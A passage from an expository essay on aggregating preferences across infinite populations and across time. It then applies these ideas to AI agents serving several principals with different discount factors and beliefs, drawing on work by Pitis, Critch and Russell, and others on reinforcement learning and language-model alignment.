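The weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum. The second part, $\varphi$, depends only on the far future, so it doesn't change when only finitely many generations gain or lose. For the forest, we can let $\varphi$ be proportional to the level at which the stream settles. If the weights on the discounted part and the long-run level sum to 1, society keeps the forest when the weight on the long-run level is more than about 0.17.

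The compromise violates finite anonymity, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't have a finite total. It also violates stationarity, so a society that applies the same formula every year may keep postponing its sacrifices for the far future. Lauwers shows that nobody can explicitly describe a $\varphi$ of the required kind for streams that never converge, such as $(1,0,1,0,\ldots)$. One can restrict the formula to streams that do converge, which may be enough for many practical purposes.

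### Risk in an infinite population

Harsanyi's theorem also changes when the population is infinite. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas show in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that Pareto indifference still makes society's evaluation a linear function of people's utilities. But the function need not be a weighted sum, because the weights on individuals no longer determine it. For example, Chichilnisky's $\varphi$ gives each generation a weight of zero but still rises if all of them gain equally.

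One of their examples gives every person the same infinitesimal weight, a positive amount smaller than any ordinary fraction. Society then ranks prospects by the expected utility of someone with an equal chance of being anybody, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. A gain for one person always counts, but any chance of the same gain for everyone, however small, counts for more. This violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory. The ranking is also complete and satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so by Zame's theorem nobody can describe it explicitly.

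Goodman and Lederman's rule is explicit but doesn't rank every pair of options. They assume that a lottery is as good as giving each person their expected level for certain. A coin toss between $(2,0,2,0,\ldots)$ and $(0,2,0,2,\ldots)$ is then as good as $(1,1,1,1,\ldots)$. But once the coin lands, neither result is better than, worse than or as good as $(1,1,1,1,\ldots)$ under the rule, because infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose.

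### Arrow's theorem without a dictator

In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that a rule for an infinite population can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including non-dictatorship. Arrow's proof repeatedly splits decisive groups, and when the population is infinite, this splitting need not end with a single person.

Fishburn's escape depends on choosing a family of decisive groups with three properties:

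- The empty group isn't decisive.
- If two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both.
- For any group, either it or everyone outside it is decisive.

Mathematicians call such a family an ultrafilter. Society prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when the people who prefer $x$ to $y$ form a decisive group. Condorcet's cycle can't arise, because if one decisive group prefers $x$ to $y$ and another prefers $y$ to $z$, the people in both groups prefer $x$ to $z$ and also form a decisive group.

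If there is no dictator, no single person is decisive. The group of everyone except Ann is then decisive, as is the group of everyone except Bob, and therefore so is the group that excludes them both. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of people, so no finite group ever affects the result. If the individuals are generations, the preferences of everyone who lives in the next million years have no effect. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered generations are decisive, and their preferences determine the result when the two halves disagree.

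Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, found a related problem in populations where we can measure the size of groups and each person is negligibly small. We can split any decisive group into two halves, one of which is also decisive, and then split that half again. After thirty splits, less than a billionth of the population decides everything. We can keep splitting forever, so there is no smallest decisive group.

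The same kind of ultrafilter can complete the overtaking criterion if we apply it to dates instead of people. One stream is then at least as good as another if the set of dates at which its running total is at least as high belongs to the ultrafilter. This gives a complete ranking of the kind Svensson proved to exist, but we can't describe it because we can't describe the ultrafilter. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete example of a voting rule like Fishburn's, for groups whose membership a computer could check. But working out the rule's results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can.

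Greaves and Lederman regard these invisible dictators as no better than Arrow's. They think the same of the corresponding results about vetoes, so they don't expect an infinite population to rescue a theory of well-being based on extended preferences.

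## Artificial agents that serve several people over time

Computer scientists face the same problems when they build a program, or "agent", to act for several people. Most of them use reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by giving it numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards by a constant factor per step. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action. An agent with Markovian rewards and a constant discount factor doesn't need a memory, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how or when the agent got there.

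### Work and play

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) asked whether a single Markovian reward can combine objectives with different discount factors. The objectives may belong to one person or several, and the people an agent acts for are called its principals.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. One objective gains 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The other gains 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Adding up the discounted totals gives these values:

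| Plan | Total for work | Total for play | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Always play | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation each day with the same weights, it gets the same answer each time, so it plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

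No other Markovian reward would solve this if the state is the same every day. Suppose that under some reward, the agent prefers playing on the first day and working from then on to always working. These plans differ only on the first day, so the reward for playing must be higher than the reward for working. But then playing on the second day is also an improvement, as is playing on the third, and so on, so the agent ranks always playing highest.

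### Why the discount factors must match

Pitis's impossibility theorem shows that the problem is general. It applies to prospects, where a prospect consists of being in some state and following some policy from there. Apart from some technical conditions, it makes three assumptions:

- Expected utility: the agent and all its principals have expected-utility preferences over prospects.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks the ways of continuing after an action just as it ranked them before taking the action.
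- Pareto indifference: if all the principals are indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.

For the core of the proof, suppose that action $a$ leads to a known state. Let $V_i(f)$ be the value to principal $i$ of following policy $f$ from that state, and let $V_i(a,f)$ be the value of taking $a$ first. The agent's corresponding values are $V_0(f)$ and $V_0(a,f)$.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, $V_0$ is a weighted sum of the principals' values, with weights $w_i$, plus a constant.
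2. By dynamic consistency, $V_0(f)$ and $V_0(a,f)$ rank policies in the same way. Two expected-utility functions that do so differ only in their zero and unit, so $V_0(a,f)=r_0+\gamma_0V_0(f)$ for some numbers $r_0$ and $\gamma_0$. The second number is the agent's discount factor.
3. Each principal has a reward and a discount factor too, so $V_i(a,f)=r_i+\gamma_iV_i(f)$. Putting this into the weighted sum and comparing two policies $f$ and $g$ gives
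$$\sum_i w_i(\gamma_i-\gamma_0)\big(V_i(f)-V_i(g)\big)=0.$$
4. If some pair of policies matters only to principal $i$, all the other terms vanish. Either $w_i$ is zero or $\gamma_i=\gamma_0$.

So the agent can give weight only to principals who share its discount factor. Jackson and Yariv reached a similar conclusion about people who share one stream of benefits. Pitis's version also covers chance events and actions that change what is possible later.

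The proof assumes that the agent's ranking depends only on the state it is in. Dropping this assumption means giving up Markovian rewards. There may be other reasons to give them up, even when everyone discounts at the same rate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) assumes a fixed discount rate and still argues that reinforcement learning with several objectives is a genuine extension of learning with one.

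### Weights that shrink at different rates

To find out what the agent should do instead, we can write out the weighted sum after one step, leaving out the constant:

$$V_0(a,f)=\sum_i w_ir_i+\sum_i (w_i\gamma_i)V_i(f).$$

The first part is the agent's reward for the action. The second part shows that the agent should give principal $i$ a weight of $w_i\gamma_i$ from the next step on. At every step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. This is Pitis's repair, and it requires the agent to keep track of one more number per principal. With constant discount factors, it is the rule Millner and Heal use to keep a group to its plans.

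In the example, both weights start at 1, so on day 0 play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. On day 1 the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play earns 0.25 and work earns 0.27. The agent therefore plays once and then works, as planned.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compute such plans when the agent's actions have lasting effects. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to.

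The agent's task is to maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs. Suppose that it considers waiting one more year before expanding. The effects, in millions of dollars discounted to the start, depend on when it does this:

| Year in which the agent waits | Alice's loss | Bob's gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

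The agent should therefore wait exactly two years. That yields a total of 14.11, compared with 13 for expanding immediately and 13.5 for never expanding. An agent that can't tell how many years have passed can do somewhat better than either extreme by expanding with probability 1/4 each year, for a total of 13.67. An agent that restarts its calculation every year, with equal weights, will keep deciding to wait two more years and never expand.

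Bahmani and colleagues prove that an optimal plan never needs to depend on more than the current state and the number of steps so far. Their algorithm starts with the distant future, where the most patient principal's interests outweigh everyone else's. It finds the best policy for her, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient principal. It then works backwards from a date after which no departure from this policy is worthwhile. The calculation is efficient unless two principals have nearly equal discount factors, when the starting date can be extremely far off.

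Leaving out the step counter lowers the total and makes the calculation harder, though engineers might prefer an agent without this memory because it seems simpler. Bahmani and colleagues show that deciding whether any such agent can reach a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive the same rewards. This means that the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient general method is known.

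### Control by the first period

The shrinking weights keep the agent consistent by making its choices on all later days follow its first-day preferences. By day 10 of the work and play example, the weight on work is 357 times the weight on play. The agent would then choose a day of play over a day of work worth 0.3 only if the play were worth more than 107. An agent switched on that day with equal weights would choose an ordinary day of play, worth 0.5, over the same day of work.

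The starting date can look as arbitrary here as it did for the shared garden. After two years, Bob opposes expanding the hotel as strongly as before, but the agent goes ahead because it still uses weights based on his earlier impatience.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which past preferences keep some influence but lose it as they age. We can see how this might work by letting the agent consult the preferences of every day so far. Suppose that it multiplies the influence of each past day's preferences by $\eta$ for every day that has gone by since. On day $t$, principal $i$ then has a weight of

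$$1+\eta\gamma_i+(\eta\gamma_i)^2+\cdots+(\eta\gamma_i)^t.$$

Today's choice between work and play doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so the agent plays as long as play's weight times 0.5 is more than work's weight times 0.3. The results for several values of $\eta$ are as follows:

| Value of $\eta$ | Days of play before the agent starts working | Total value, seen from day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It never starts | 1.00 |
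| 0.5 | It never starts | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.06 |

On day 0 the agent has no past preferences to consider, so it always plans to play only once. Old preferences can stop it from procrastinating forever if they fade slowly enough, but they don't make it keep to its plan. Even with $\eta=1$ it plays for three days, because each new day's preferences count as much as the first day's. The compromise therefore gives up some consistency to reduce the influence of the starting date, and somebody still has to choose $\eta$.

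An agent can discount past benefits instead of past preferences. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study an agent that repeatedly divides goods among people and tries to be fair over time. The agent keeps a score for each person. At every step it multiplies the score by a number $\gamma_p$ and adds the person's latest benefit. The score is therefore just the latest benefit when $\gamma_p=0$ and the total of all benefits so far when $\gamma_p=1$.

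In one of their examples, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins her. Suppose one item arrives at each step, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the agent always tries to make the lower score as high as possible. An agent that never forgets gives Bob the next ten items. With $\gamma_p=0.9$ he gets five in a row before Alice gets another, and with $\gamma_p=0.5$ he gets only one.

Kumar and Yeoh's main reason for forgetting is practical. If old benefits never fade, the scores can grow without limit, and the agent has to learn what to do for more and more combinations of them. If they do fade, no score can exceed the largest possible benefit divided by $1-\gamma_p$, which is 10 times that benefit when $\gamma_p=0.9$. In their experiments, an agent learned fair policies with fading scores but failed with permanent ones as the task got longer. This practical advantage doesn't show that five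 items are fairer to Bob than ten. Kumar and Yeoh also offer a moral reason. Alice took nothing from Bob while he was away, so it may be unfair to make her compensate him for those ten steps.

### Betting on whose forecast is right

Patience can change an agent's weights, and so can disagreement among its principals about probabilities. Computer scientists found this second effect several years before Pitis's theorem. Critch (2017) proved the first version of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017) illustrated it in *Servant of Many Masters* with an example involving a cake.

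Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide a cake equally between them or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always divides the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each has an expected utility of $0.9\times30=27$, so both prefer this policy.

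A robot with fixed weights that add up to 1 can't follow this policy. It will give Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and Bob the whole cake only if his is. So its weights have to depend on the colour it sees.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by her own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w_i$, the agent always maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities in which principal $i$ has a weight proportional to

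$$w_i\,p_i(\text{observations so far}\mid\text{actions so far}).$$

The agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability she gave to what the agent has observed. It also uses her own beliefs to estimate how well she will do. If everyone has the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi.

To prove this, imagine that a coin toss decides whose beliefs about the world are true, Alice's or Bob's, and whose utility counts. The coin's odds are the starting weights. The expected utility of any policy in this imaginary world is the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, so the best policy there is Pareto-optimal for them. As the agent observes the world, it uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that the coin chose Alice, which is also the weight on her utility. With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake changes the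 weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 27, and dividing it scores 20.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a one-in-five chance of going astray. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success cut the second principal's weight relative to the first's by a fifth, and after eight successful moves the agent turned towards goal 1. On a slippery lake, the first move went astray. Because the first principal had thought that impossible, their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

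The researchers also estimated how the losing principal's expectations would change along the way. On the lake where moves always succeeded, the second principal would have expected to do well until the agent turned, and much worse after that. Desai and colleagues note that someone in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating, as Bob might when the time comes to expand the hotel.

Pitis objects to the result, and the cake example illustrates one possible reason. Alice and Bob's unanimity is spurious, like that of the duellists, and dividing the cake would produce a total utility of 40 rather than 30, whatever its colour. It also seems wrong for a person's interests to count for less because she made a bad forecast, since someone who was mistaken about the ice cares just as much about reaching her goal.

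I think the rule makes more sense as a prediction about contracts than as a principle of fairness. Two countries that plan to build an agent together can each refuse to take part, and if they disagree about the future, each will want terms that favor it when its own forecast comes true. Even then, Critch and Russell have to assume that each side knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change its mind. A public authority that acts for people who can't refuse has much less reason to favor those whose forecasts come true.

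The agent could instead combine the principals' beliefs into one forecast, but they may not all welcome that. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers a group whose members value each outcome by the logarithm of the probability they give it, and who pool their beliefs by geometric averaging. Pooling can benefit every member only when there are three or more possible outcomes, and then only for some combinations of beliefs.

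### Language models with many users

In these theorems, the utilities and discount factors of the agent's principals are known. Developers of language models usually start instead with people's judgements of individual answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers more often. When people disagree, learning the scores aggregates their preferences, even if no one deliberately chose an aggregation rule.

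That rule is the Borda count in the idealised case where the developers have unlimited data for one prompt and the reward model can give any score to any answer. At the best fit, an answer's average predicted chance of winning a comparison equals the share of comparisons it actually wins, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so rewards and Borda scores rank the answers identically. The method therefore shares the Borda count's sensitivity to minor variants. Including many paraphrases of one answer in the comparisons can change the scores of other answers without anyone changing their opinion.

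We can learn little from these comparisons about how to trade one person's benefits next year against another's today. That requires people to compare whole policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting rules to this purpose. There are infinitely many policies, so one can't count how many a person ranks below a given one. The paper describes each policy by how often it leads to each action in each state, which turns the set of policies into a geometric solid. The volume of the part that a person ranks below a given policy can then replace the count.

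Other researchers keep utilities but replace the plain sum. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses generalised means, which raise each person's total reward to a power $p$, average the results and take the $p$-th root. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ give more weight to the worst off. The designer has to choose between applying the formula to people's totals on each run and then taking the expected value, which favours equal results, and applying it to people's expected totals, which favours equal chances. Egalitarians divide in the same way over tossing a coin for an indivisible good.

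Little work combines all this with differences in patience and beliefs. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a separate utility function and lets users differ in their roles and in what they may see. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) examines four ways of aggregating welfare, all of which treat the people affected symmetrically, and lists differences in time preference and risk tolerance as an open problem. It also notes that standard learning methods split a long decision into one step now and the value of everything after it, which some welfare criteria don't allow.
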